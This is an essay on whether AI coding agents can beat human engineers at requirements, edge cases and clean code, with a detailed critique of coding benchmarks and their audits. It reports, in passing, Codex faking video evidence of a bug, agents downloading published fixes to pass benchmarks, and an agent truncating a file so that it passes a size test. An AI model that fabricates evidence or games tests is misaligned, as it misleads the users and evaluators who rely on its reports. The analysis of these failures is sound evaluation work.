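# Could AI Become Better Than Human Engineers at Specifications, Edge Cases and Clean Code?

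## What it would mean to be better than a human engineer

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a program should do, building it, and keeping it useful as its users and their needs change. Many engineers now leave one part of that work, writing code, to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model, a system trained on large quantities of text and code, that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and executing commands. The result of each step goes back into the model before it takes the next one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, had not edited a line of code by hand since November. He still checked what the agent wrote, and did not think programmers could be entirely hands-off yet, especially when many people run the program.

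It is harder to say whether AI could also surpass people at the judgement around the code, such as working out what users need, foreseeing unusual cases, choosing a design and leaving code that others can maintain. Part of the difficulty is that "better" has more than one sense, and on the same piece of work an agent can be better than an engineer in one sense and worse in another.

### How a change to software comes about

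Most software work involves changing a program that already exists. A repository holds the program's files and the history of every earlier change, and a new change starts with a request. Suppose a company runs a web application that small firms use to send invoices, and a customer asks the company to let users export their data as a spreadsheet.

That sentence leaves nearly everything open. The engineer first has to work out the requirements, meaning what the customer needs the software to do, whether or not they have said so. A question or two will settle some of them, such as whether to export all invoices or only this year's. Customers leave out others because they seem too obvious to mention. For example, the owner of a firm can see every invoice in this application, while a sales assistant can see only her own, and the exported file has to follow the same rule. If the engineer misses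 that requirement, the export could leak the firm's accounts to its own staff.

The engineer turns the requirements into a specification, which states what the program must do so that somebody can later check the code against it. For the export it might be a paragraph: a signed-in user can download one file that holds every invoice the user may see, one per row, with these columns in this order. Many teams write down less than that and settle the rest in conversation. This becomes a bigger problem with agents, according to inside-it.ch's *Dirigenten gesucht*, a Swiss trade article that presents the practice of Amazon Web Services, which sells its own agent tool. In the article's example, a request to add a login, a usable specification fixes which roles can access which data, what happens when a login expires, and which test proves that outsiders stay out. The agent fills any gap in the instructions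 with its own decision, and correcting those decisions later takes longer than writing a good specification would have. Even the word "fast" leaves a gap, because it could mean quick responses, quick delivery or a low price, and the agent has not heard the team discussions that would settle which.

Edge cases are unusual inputs, states or sequences of events that the program must still handle correctly. Suppose an export has handled ten thousand invoices correctly, but one firm has a client called "=Design Studio". Spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so the name may turn into an error message, and a malicious client could supply a harmful formula.

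The engineer also has to choose a design. The server can build the file while the user waits, which takes little code and works well for a firm with three hundred invoices. For a firm with two million, the connection may time out before the file is ready. The server can instead build the file in the background and send the user a link, but then somebody has to decide where to store the files, how long to keep them and who may open the link. The right choice depends on how large the accounts are now and how large they will become, and the engineer cannot find the second in the repository.

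Next the engineer writes the implementation, which is the code itself, and tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Code can work without being clean. The quickest implementation copies the lines that select invoices for the on-screen list and pastes them into the export, and it passes every test. A cleaner one moves the rule about who may see what into a single function that both the screen and the export call. Users cannot tell the two versions apart. A year later, the company decides that assistants may no longer see paid invoices. If the code was copied, an engineer who doesn't know about the copy changes the rule only for the screen, and assistants can still export paid invoices. The cleaner version has better maintainability, which means people can understand and change it later with less work and less risk.

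*You have to beat the models at something* (Goedecke, 2026) suggests that current agents go wrong mostly through ignorance. Goedecke, a software engineer writing from his own experience, now rarely sees agents make simple logic errors. He more often sees them rewrite logic for which the program already has a module, make a change in the wrong system, or adopt a style that does not match the surrounding code.

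Finally, the engineer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to alter the repository. A maintainer, who decides which changes go in, reads the altered lines and may ask for corrections. The maintainer merges the change once it is mergeable, meaning that its behaviour, tests, scope and style are good enough.

A coding agent can go through most of these stages in one sitting. It searches the repository for the code behind the invoice list, reads it, drafts a plan, edits the files and runs the tests. If a test fails, the error message goes back into the model and the agent edits again until the tests pass and it can open a pull request. This leaves a person to assign the task and review the result, which the Gradient Institute describes as a general shift away from writing or overseeing each line. Russo (2026), who leads engineering work at the video company HeyGen, writes in *Engineering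 Judgment Matters More Than Ever* that he usually first sees an implementation in the pull request, then reads it as he normally would and spends time validating the outcome.

Some teams have reduced the human role further. In Kiro Crew, an Amazon project that inside-it.ch describes, one agent labels incoming bug reports and a separate process decides whether a coding agent should write a fix. The fix goes through automatic tests and several AI reviewers, which run on different models so that they do not all miss the same things. A rejected fix goes back to the coding agent. The pipeline merges simple changes automatically, and a human decides on the rest. In *Joy & Curiosity #105*, Ball reports that at Amp, the coding-agent company where he works, the agent can also release changes to users, monitor the rollout and read the logs.

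The invoice firm's needs are the same whether a human or an AI does the work. A product executive at the software vendor Gearset argues in TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?* that agents' changes should face the same testing, review and approval as human ones. Applying the same checks to both seems the right place to start a comparison.

### Five ways to rank two engineers

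Suppose Anna and Ben each complete a hundred changes of about the size of the spreadsheet export. The figures are invented.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Working days for all 100 changes | 100 | 20 |
| Average quality out of 10, with a serious failure scored 0 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Serious failures after release | 1 | 4 |
| Changes accepted at the first attempt | 75 | 60 |
| Changes accepted after one round of comments | 90 | 95 |

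Suppose Anna finishes one change a day and Ben finishes five. Ben's ordinary changes are also better, rated 8 to Anna's 7, and his average stays higher even if failures count as zeros. But four in every hundred of his changes leak somebody's data or do something equally bad, compared with one in every hundred of Anna's. Whether Ben is the better engineer depends on how long these failures take to clean up. If each takes *c* working days, a hundred changes take Anna 100 + *c* days in total and Ben 20 + 4*c*. Ben's total is lower when *c* is less than 80/3, or about 27 days. He is plainly the better engineer for a hobby site, where a failure takes an afternoon to fix, but a bank should hire Anna because its failures can take longer than 27 days to clean up.

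The same split appears with real agents. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several impossible answers, Codex named a plausible one, and when Luu asked for proof, it produced a video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu was suspicious, so he repeated the check by hand. Codex had recorded the video in an artificial browser environment that it set up to imitate the bug. The next change it named was the right one, and Luu still considered the exercise a huge saving of time. But he also says, roughly, that an employer who cared about trustworthy evidence would have fired a person for faking the video.

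Time saved in writing code can also be lost in review. The TechRadar article describes a hypothetical team that used to produce ten changes for review and now produces forty, and the delay may only have moved from writing to review. The same article cites a Sonar survey in which 38% of developers said that AI-generated code takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

Anna does better at the first attempt, but Ben overtakes her once a reviewer has commented. The supply of feedback matters a great deal for agents, because they can run a test hundreds of times with little effort. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives rough estimates of the effect, using the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. On software tasks whose results take little effort to check, the horizon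 seems to be around twenty times longer than on the standard task suite of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, it looks two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Together, those guesses imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer for the most checkable work than for ordinary work. For the spreadsheet export, an agent can easily check that the file opens and the columns are right, but it has no way to check for a requirement that nobody has thought of.

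A ranking also depends on whom the agent is compared with. Goedecke judges engineers by "value over replacement", meaning what they add beyond the average engineer in the same position, and he now asks what they add beyond GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. An agent could beat the average engineer while the best engineers stayed well ahead. A team is harder to beat than its members. If a colleague reads Ben's changes and catches three of his four failures, the pair has Ben's quality and Anna's safety record, though the review takes some of the colleague's time.

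### When is an agent "superhuman"?

Around the turn of 2026, programmers who used Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.5 argued in online forums about whether the agent was already superhuman at coding. They largely agreed that it wrote reasonable code far faster than a person, did not tire, and could work on several jobs at once. They also largely agreed that it stuck with bad ideas too long and needed a person to choose the architecture, the way a program is divided into parts.

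Some called this superhuman coding. By "coding" they meant turning a settled plan into code, and they granted that the agent was not superhuman at software engineering as a whole. Others wanted to reserve "superhuman" for work that people could not do even with more time and money, and they judged the agent's individual solutions to be no better than a good professional's. A sceptic could point out that an ordinary code editor carries out a large mechanical rewrite in seconds, and nobody calls it a better programmer. On this view, the agent deserves the label when it works without guidance and its pull requests pass review by a competent team.

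Ball instead attributes quarrels about agents to how much people have used them. People who have barely tried the latest models conclude that agents cannot write code, while very heavy users say that agents now write better software than humans. That must explain some of the disagreement (though Ball's employer has an interest in the second view), but it does not explain a dispute among daily users of the same agent. Agents have also improved since then. Goedecke says that engineers were still better than models at making working changes to large programs at the start of 2026, but no longer were by the end of August. This improvement makes the sceptics' standard easier to meet, but it does not settle which standard "better" refers to.

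### Superhuman coder and automated coder

Forecasters have to define "better than a human engineer" in advance so that they can tell whether a prediction has come true. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. A leading AI company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its computing budget would be enough to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing the coding tasks of AI research, on average, thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to do these tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise. Coding tasks include carrying out experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first.

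For a company with 100 research engineers, that means 3,000 agents, each doing in a day what takes the best engineer thirty days. The agents must be superhuman in speed, number and cost, but need only match the best engineer in quality. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario, restates the milestone as an AI that is as productive as a company that made all its coders as competent as its best one, sped each of them up thirtyfold and had thirty copies of each.

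The definition does not separately require fewer serious failures. Lifland and Jurkovic's intermediate steps toward a superhuman coder start from 80% reliability on projects that take a person about a month, with no limit on how bad the failures in the other 20% may be. The steps do cover feedback. In the early ones the agent gets clear instructions and ready-made tests, and in a later one it gets only a vague description of what the project should deliver, which is much closer to the customer's sentence about spreadsheets. The forecasters' median estimates for that step ranged from 3 to about 18 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

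The automated coder, which the AI Futures Project has since made its main coding milestone, sets a lower bar. It can replace an AI project's entire coding staff if, using 5% of the computing supply, it lets the project move as fast without human coders as it would have with them and no AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restated this test as whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept that version in August.

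This milestone compares AI with the company's own staff as a team, and no longer requires thirtyfold speed. The staff work without AI in this comparison, so the milestone could be reached while engineers with agents still outperformed agents alone. Only total output counts, so an automated coder could write worse code than the best engineer, and break things more often, if it produced enough code to make up the difference. Untidy code would count against it only to the extent that it slowed the project down.

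In November the group shifted the focus of its forecasts again, this time to a superhuman AI researcher (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group thinks this system is likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

All three milestones concern work inside an AI company, where the people who want the code are mostly researchers who work nearby and can explain what they meant. The invoice company's customer, by contrast, is a stranger who has asked for a spreadsheet and will not mention the sales assistant.

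## What tests on real repositories measure

The customer who wanted a spreadsheet left the engineer to work out almost everything, but most published scores for coding agents come from tasks where somebody has already written down the request and has tests to check whether the code meets it. The best-known scores come from SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading) that researchers built in 2023 from the histories of open-source projects.

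### One task, from issue to score

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, once had a bug that let usernames end in a line break. Line breaks are invisible on most screens, so two different users could appear to have the same name. Django checked each name against a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of the text or just before a final line break. Somebody reported the issue, and the fix replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text.

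SWE-bench turns the issue into a task by giving the agent the issue's text and the repository as it stood before the fix. The agent has to change the code without seeing the tests that grade the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of these tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. For this task, such a test could check that Django refuses a name that ends with a line break. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass before and after the real fix, and they catch changes that break something else, such as a pattern so strict that it also refuses ordinary names. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it solves.

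The builders took the new tests from the pull request that fixed each issue. This requires little work and can be done for thousands of issues. But whoever wrote those tests was checking one particular fix and had no reason to make sure the tests would also accept a different one.

When SWE-bench came out in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set was 74.9% in the second half of 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives the leading system's score as 97.00% on 1 September 2026. The 1.96% and 97.00% scores come from different sets of tasks, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by that difference.

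### What the audits found

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, after an audit of the 138 tasks that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue. An agent that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails before any checks run. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The pull request behind one task from sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three even though the task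 describes only one.

OpenAI audited tasks that a good model kept failing, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found errors in 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI did not audit.

Even so, the 82 tasks make a score of 97% hard to take at face value. A system with that score failed 15 tasks. If all 15 were among the 82, it still passed 67 tasks that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. It may have passed some of them by guessing well, since a model that follows a project's conventions could guess a name like `get_annotation`. It probably passed many of the others by remembering the published fix.

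OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories. The changes are larger, averaging 107 lines across four files, and people rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements. At launch in 2025, the best model, GPT-5, resolved 23.3% of the public tasks, and eight months later the best score was 80.3%.

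In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

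Many of the faults had also appeared in Verified, such as tests that were too strict and descriptions that omitted what the tests required. Other tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass, and the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. Without those tasks, their count of faulty ones falls to roughly 25% of the set. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, reached a similar figure, judging 15 to 24% of the tasks to be unsolvable.

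The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI named no successor to SWE-bench Pro this time. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

### Remembering the fix, or looking it up

The projects behind SWE-bench and their fixes are public, and AI companies train models on public code, so a model may have seen the answer to a task before attempting it. Researchers call this contamination. To test for it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each Verified task and up to 15 turns to get three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reproduce them. All three could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only the identifier of the user-name task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash returned the one-symbol fix with the right line numbers.

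Memory helps most on the faulty tasks. For another Django issue, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model solved the task. A model that had not been trained on Django's release notes could have written an equally good fix and failed the tests.

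One way to avoid contamination is to test models on private code. Scale Labs drew 276 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks from 18 private codebases owned by startups. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 scored about 23% on the public tasks and 14.9% on these private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Contamination could explain the lower scores on private tasks, but so could private code being harder to work with.

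An agent with the right tools can also look up a fix that it doesn't remember. On 28 July 2026, Scale Labs had to change the data in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark that includes writing tests for existing software, because models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to do this. They downloaded the published fix, searched the project's recorded history for it or, in some cases, read it in the source files of packages. Using an existing fix is often sensible in ordinary work, but a benchmark score is supposed to predict what the agent will do when nobody has fixed the bug yet. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* now gives an otherwise passing attempt zero if the agent broke the rules, for example by accessing solution material.

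### How grading errors change a score

Tests that are too strict lower a score and tests that are too lax raise it. Suppose an agent truly solves a share *s* of the tasks. The grader wrongly accepts a share *a* of its bad solutions (false positives) and wrongly rejects a share *b* of its good ones (false negatives). Then

observed score = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

Suppose the agent solves half the tasks, and the grader accepts 20% of wrong solutions (*a* = 0.2) and rejects 10% of correct ones (*b* = 0.1). The grader then accepts correct solutions to 0.45 of the tasks and wrong solutions to another 0.10, so the agent scores 0.55. This is close to the true rate of 0.50 only because the two errors nearly cancel out. A perfect agent would score only 0.90, because it would have no wrong solutions to offset the correct ones the grader rejects. An agent that got everything wrong would score 0.20.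 Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved raises the score by only seven points.

The two error rates also depend on the agent. An agent that remembers the names the tests expect has a lower *b*, and one that exploits gaps in the tests has a higher *a*. With the error rates above, an agent that truly solves 60% of the tasks would score 0.62. A second agent that truly solves only 55% would score 0.64 if it had seen the published fixes and the grader therefore never rejected its correct solutions.

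*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often benchmarks accept bad solutions, using 4,487 passing attempts by models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each attempt, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description and wrote new tests for the ones that the solution might violate. It kept only the tests that the benchmark's own reference solution passed. A second AI agent then removed tests that required more than the description did. Of the attempts, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one remaining test.

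In one of the failed attempts, the agent added a feature to a small programming language for assigning values to a list in reverse order. Its code read from the same list it was writing to, so reversing the list 1, 2, 3 in place would give 1, 2, 1. The benchmark's tests missed the bug because they only took the new values from a separate list. Another task required one compressed file to be smaller than another, and the test compared only their lengths. The agent cut off the end of the first file until it was small enough, which left a file that no program could decompress.

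The table gives the results for the three largest benchmarks in the study. The last column is calculated from the published counts, assuming the tests rejected no correct solutions (*b* = 0).

| Benchmark | Resolve rate | Rate after the new tests | Share of passing attempts that failed them | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% | 0.24 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.4% | 36.4% | 29.2% | 0.24 |
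| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 25.8% | 43.5% | 0.27 |

A bad solution has about the same chance, *a*, of passing the tests on all three benchmarks. Verified looks far more reliable than DeepSWE, a newer benchmark whose builders wrote their own tests, because a much smaller share of its passing attempts were bad. But agents produced fewer bad solutions on Verified, so fewer could pass. If the tests also rejected some correct solutions, as the audits suggest, the real values of *a* are higher.

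The study provides less evidence about how agents compare with people, because its method guarantees that the reference solution passes every new test, so no human-written code could fail. An engineer's ordinary pull request might also fail if an AI agent spent hours looking for a requirement that it violates. Task descriptions are also often open to interpretation. In a reduced version of the audit, Yao and colleagues ran tests that they had written for one solution against the other solutions to the same task. This version failed 1,822 DeepSWE attempts instead of 1,240, and only about half of those verdicts matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

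Some graders make the opposite mistake and reject acceptable solutions. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built benchmarks from private code at Meta, where a language model grades each solution by comparing it with the change that Meta's engineers merged. Three engineering experts checked 58 of the verdicts and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were rejections. In each, the description had left out some detail of the merged change, such as the priority of an item, and the model marked the agent down for not matching it. The sample is small, with one expert per task, but the pattern makes sense. A grader that compares solutions with a known answer will tend to penalize differences, whereas a fixed set of tests passes solutions with mistakes that no test checks for.

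### The newer benchmarks

DeepSWE's builders wrote new tasks for existing projects instead of collecting old fixes, so models can't have memorized published answers. They also wrote the tests from the task description. According to *MemTrace* (2026), DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 repositories, nearly all of them in Python, TypeScript or Go. By early October 2026, the benchmark could no longer separate some of the strongest models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 71.4% and 72.3% for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If DeepSWE's tests accept wrong solutions from these models as often as Yao and colleagues found they did from earlier ones, an agent that scores 72% has correctly solved about 62% of the tasks.

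Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work that an agent can do by typing commands, including software engineering. Faulty tasks can hold down its scores substantially. An update in May fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, and the result for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1% with the same model (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* explains that some of the old tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, while others gave the agent too little time or computing power to finish a valid solution, or had instructions that did not match the tests. GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% on the corrected version in September.

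Scores fell back on the next version, 3.0, for which Terminal-Bench reports 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Fable 5. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and fixed 19 more. Two of the eight had public solutions, and two had become too easy, with every model in the latest generation solving them five times out of five. That left 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Artificial Analysis now uses version 4.1. Because the maintainers keep removing tasks that agents have mastered, scores can stay level from one version to the next while agents improve.

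ExpertCrowd-SWE, published in November 2026, tries to grade a change more as a maintainer would. Experienced engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote its 100 tasks, mostly for open-source projects they know well. The typical request is 148 words long, and the author's solution changes 471 lines. The agent works offline and cannot read the project's later history, so it cannot look up a fix.

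Each task's author divides the credit among about ten criteria, and a program checks nearly all of them by running the code. Some criteria are "blockers", and a solution that fails one has its score capped at, for example, 60%. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", such as a rule that the agent must not change the project's existing tests, and breaking one means a score of zero. To test the graders, the builders wrote a different but valid solution for 35 tasks, which the grader had to accept, and a cheat for 30 tasks, which it had to reject.

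Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task, between 1 and 10 October.

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
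| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The average score includes partial credit, so the share of attempts with full credit is the figure to compare with a resolve rate. By that measure, the best agent fully met the request in about a quarter of its attempts. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit on all five attempts. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but on all five attempts for only nine, so a single attempt isn't reliable enough for someone who can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Astra succeeded on fewer tasks but repeated its successes more often.

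The weaker models sometimes did better than the stronger ones. On a task about cancelling jobs in the queueing library Asynq, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite this as their clearest case of a gate catching behaviour that would have earned credit on ordinary tests.

The builders chose these 100 tasks because current models found them difficult, so we can't conclude that agents fail three out of four ordinary requests. Choosing tasks this way can also let in faulty graders, because a task whose grader rejects good solutions looks like a hard one. OpenAI found many such tasks among o3's failures. On the hardest task in ExpertCrowd-SWE, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be very hard, or the grader may reject all their solutions for the same reason. A senior engineer checked every task, but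 an independent audit of the graders is still only planned.

The scores may also be slightly too high because the researchers discarded and reran any attempt in which an agent ran out of steps or reached its output limit. A customer would have counted those attempts as failures. There were 27 with Opus 5.5 and 55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### What a high score establishes

Allowing for some grading errors, a high score on these benchmarks shows that an agent can take a clear request, navigate a large program it did not write, and make the requested change without breaking anything the tests cover. This is a large part of many engineers' work, and models could hardly do any of it in 2023.

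But in these tests, somebody else has already decided what to ask for. Every task in SWE-bench comes from a change that the maintainers accepted, so telling the customer that the feature is a bad idea is never the right response. The rules that make a benchmark fair also exclude some requirements. OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests enforce something that the agent could not reasonably infer. The rule that sales assistants may export only their own invoices would be fair to test, because the agent can find it in the code behind the on-screen list. But if the customer's accountant uses a program that reads dates in only one format, the agent can't learn that from the repository. An engineer would find out by asking, while an agent that works alone on a written task has nobody to ask.

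Edge cases are a similar problem. The Django task involves one, but the agent learns from the issue that usernames can end in a line break. The hard part for Django's engineers was thinking of that before anybody reported it. When a danger isn't in the description, agents often miss it. Kadam ran thirteen current models on several benchmarks, including SusVibes, which tests whether working code is also secure. On about four in ten SusVibes tasks, the strongest agents wrote code that worked but was insecure.

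The benchmarks also give little weight to how easy the code is to maintain. An export that copies the permission rule and one that shares it with the on-screen list would both pass every test when first written. ExpertCrowd-SWE required its authors to ask themselves whether they would merge a change, a question that includes maintainability. Yet only 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight goes to criteria that need a reviewer's judgement, which a language model supplies. METR asked maintainers to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

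## Finding out what the software should do

An engineer who receives a vague request can question the people who made it. Engineers call this requirements elicitation, and most of the benchmarks described so far don't allow it. Several newer ones give a coding agent an incomplete request and let it ask questions, though another language model usually answers them.

### Words, needs and specifications

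The invoice company's customer asks for a spreadsheet, and the specification describes one. But she needs to get her sales figures to her accountant every quarter without retyping them. An export can match her request and the specification and still be useless to her if the accountant's program cannot read its dates. If she had explained what the file was for, the engineer might have offered to send the figures straight to that program instead.

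Turning a client's words into a good specification takes several steps, and task 053 in *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate them. In this task, the agent has to write software that works on historical data. The client's rule and the outcome below come from the benchmark, but the conversation is invented.

The engineer first has to notice what the request leaves out. People who ask for a program usually describe ordinary data, so they may not say what should happen when the history is empty or damaged.

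Next she decides whether to ask or assume. Let *p* be the chance that her guess is wrong, *L* the working time lost if it is, and *c* the time a question takes. Asking saves time on average when *pL* is greater than *c*. She may easily guess the wrong column order for a spreadsheet, but moving a column takes a minute. She may be 95% sure that sales assistants should export only their own invoices, but if a leak takes twenty working days to clean up, the expected loss from guessing is one day, while a question takes ten minutes. In task 053, if a program treated damaged records as an empty history, somebody with years of data would see a message saying there was nothing to show, and might believe it.

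The question then has to distinguish between the possible behaviors. A useful question is whether the program should return an empty result or stop with an error when the history is empty, and which it should do when the history is damaged. The client in task 053 wanted an empty result for an empty history and an error for a damaged one. "Should it handle bad data properly?" would not have revealed this, because every client will say yes.

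Sometimes the answers conflict. Suppose the client's colleague says the program must never stop with an error. He may have been thinking only of empty histories, or of an older version of the program, and the engineer can find that out. If he really disagrees with the client, somebody has to decide between them.

Finally, the engineer records the decision where whoever writes the code will use it, as a sentence, a test or a formal specification that a machine can check. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, failed at roughly this step in task 053. It stated the rule correctly when the researchers asked it to explain the requirement, but its code began by converting any data it received into a list. An empty dictionary, Python's structure for labelled values, should have counted as damaged data. The conversion turned it into an empty list, which counted as a valid history, so the program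 returned an empty result instead of an error.

### Questioning a client

SWE-Clar has 100 such tasks. Li and colleagues took them from jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They used GPT-6 Astra to extract 512 client requirements, about five per task, from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers. Each requirement has a question to test whether the agent understands it and acceptance tests to check whether the software meets it. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests agreed.

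The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and has the full list of requirements. The agent can ask any number of questions. The client answers focused ones, but if the agent asks for everything at once, the client asks which part to discuss first. A second copy of Luna checks the client's replies and sends back inaccurate or incomplete ones for correction before the agent sees them.

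When the agent decides it knows enough, the conversation ends and the researchers start two runs from that point. In one, the agent writes the software and passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, it answers the questions about the requirements, and Luna grades each answer as correct (1), partial (0.5) or incorrect (0). The runs are separate because a question such as "What happens if the history is damaged?" would reveal a gap the agent had not noticed.

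The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, shows how many of the requirements that a model's software failed to meet were ones the model had explained correctly.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score on requirement questions | Failed requirements that the model had explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 51% |
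| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 41% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 45% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 34% |

The order at the top is uncertain because there are only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 76% for Astra and from 53% to 72% for Opus 5. Astra also helped build the tasks, which may have favoured it.

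Asking questions made a large difference. Li and colleagues tested Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash under two further conditions. With no client to question, the models passed only 6% and 5% of the tasks. With the complete requirements from the start, they passed 75% and 71%. That cut Luna's failures from 51 tasks in the ordinary test to 25, and Flash's from 61 to 29, so about half of these two models' failures in the ordinary test came from information they had not obtained.

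All nine models stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, they had obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the initial materials, though they could have asked more questions. Misunderstanding the replies was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the models described it incorrectly 3% to 6% of the time and left out something important another 2% to 15% of the time.

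The strongest model's failures came more from not using what it knew than from not knowing enough. In the other run, Astra had correctly explained about two thirds of the requirements that its software failed. This probably overstates the problem, because the question can prompt the model to think of a case it never considered while coding. An engineer asked about damaged data will also give a better answer than one who has to remember that data can be damaged.

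The missing information also includes exact field names and error codes, which the acceptance tests depend on and the simulated client has. A real client will often have no opinion about error codes and leave them to the freelancer. An agent that chose a sensible code without asking could therefore fail a task here even though it would satisfy a real client.

When Li and colleagues let the agents keep asking questions while they wrote the code, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. They suggest that the models confused their old assumptions with the client's newer answers. If that is right, recording decisions matters a great deal, because an engineer who keeps an up-to-date list does not have to reconstruct them from a long conversation. Both models are small and cheap, though, and the stronger ones may cope better.

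### Questioning a whole company

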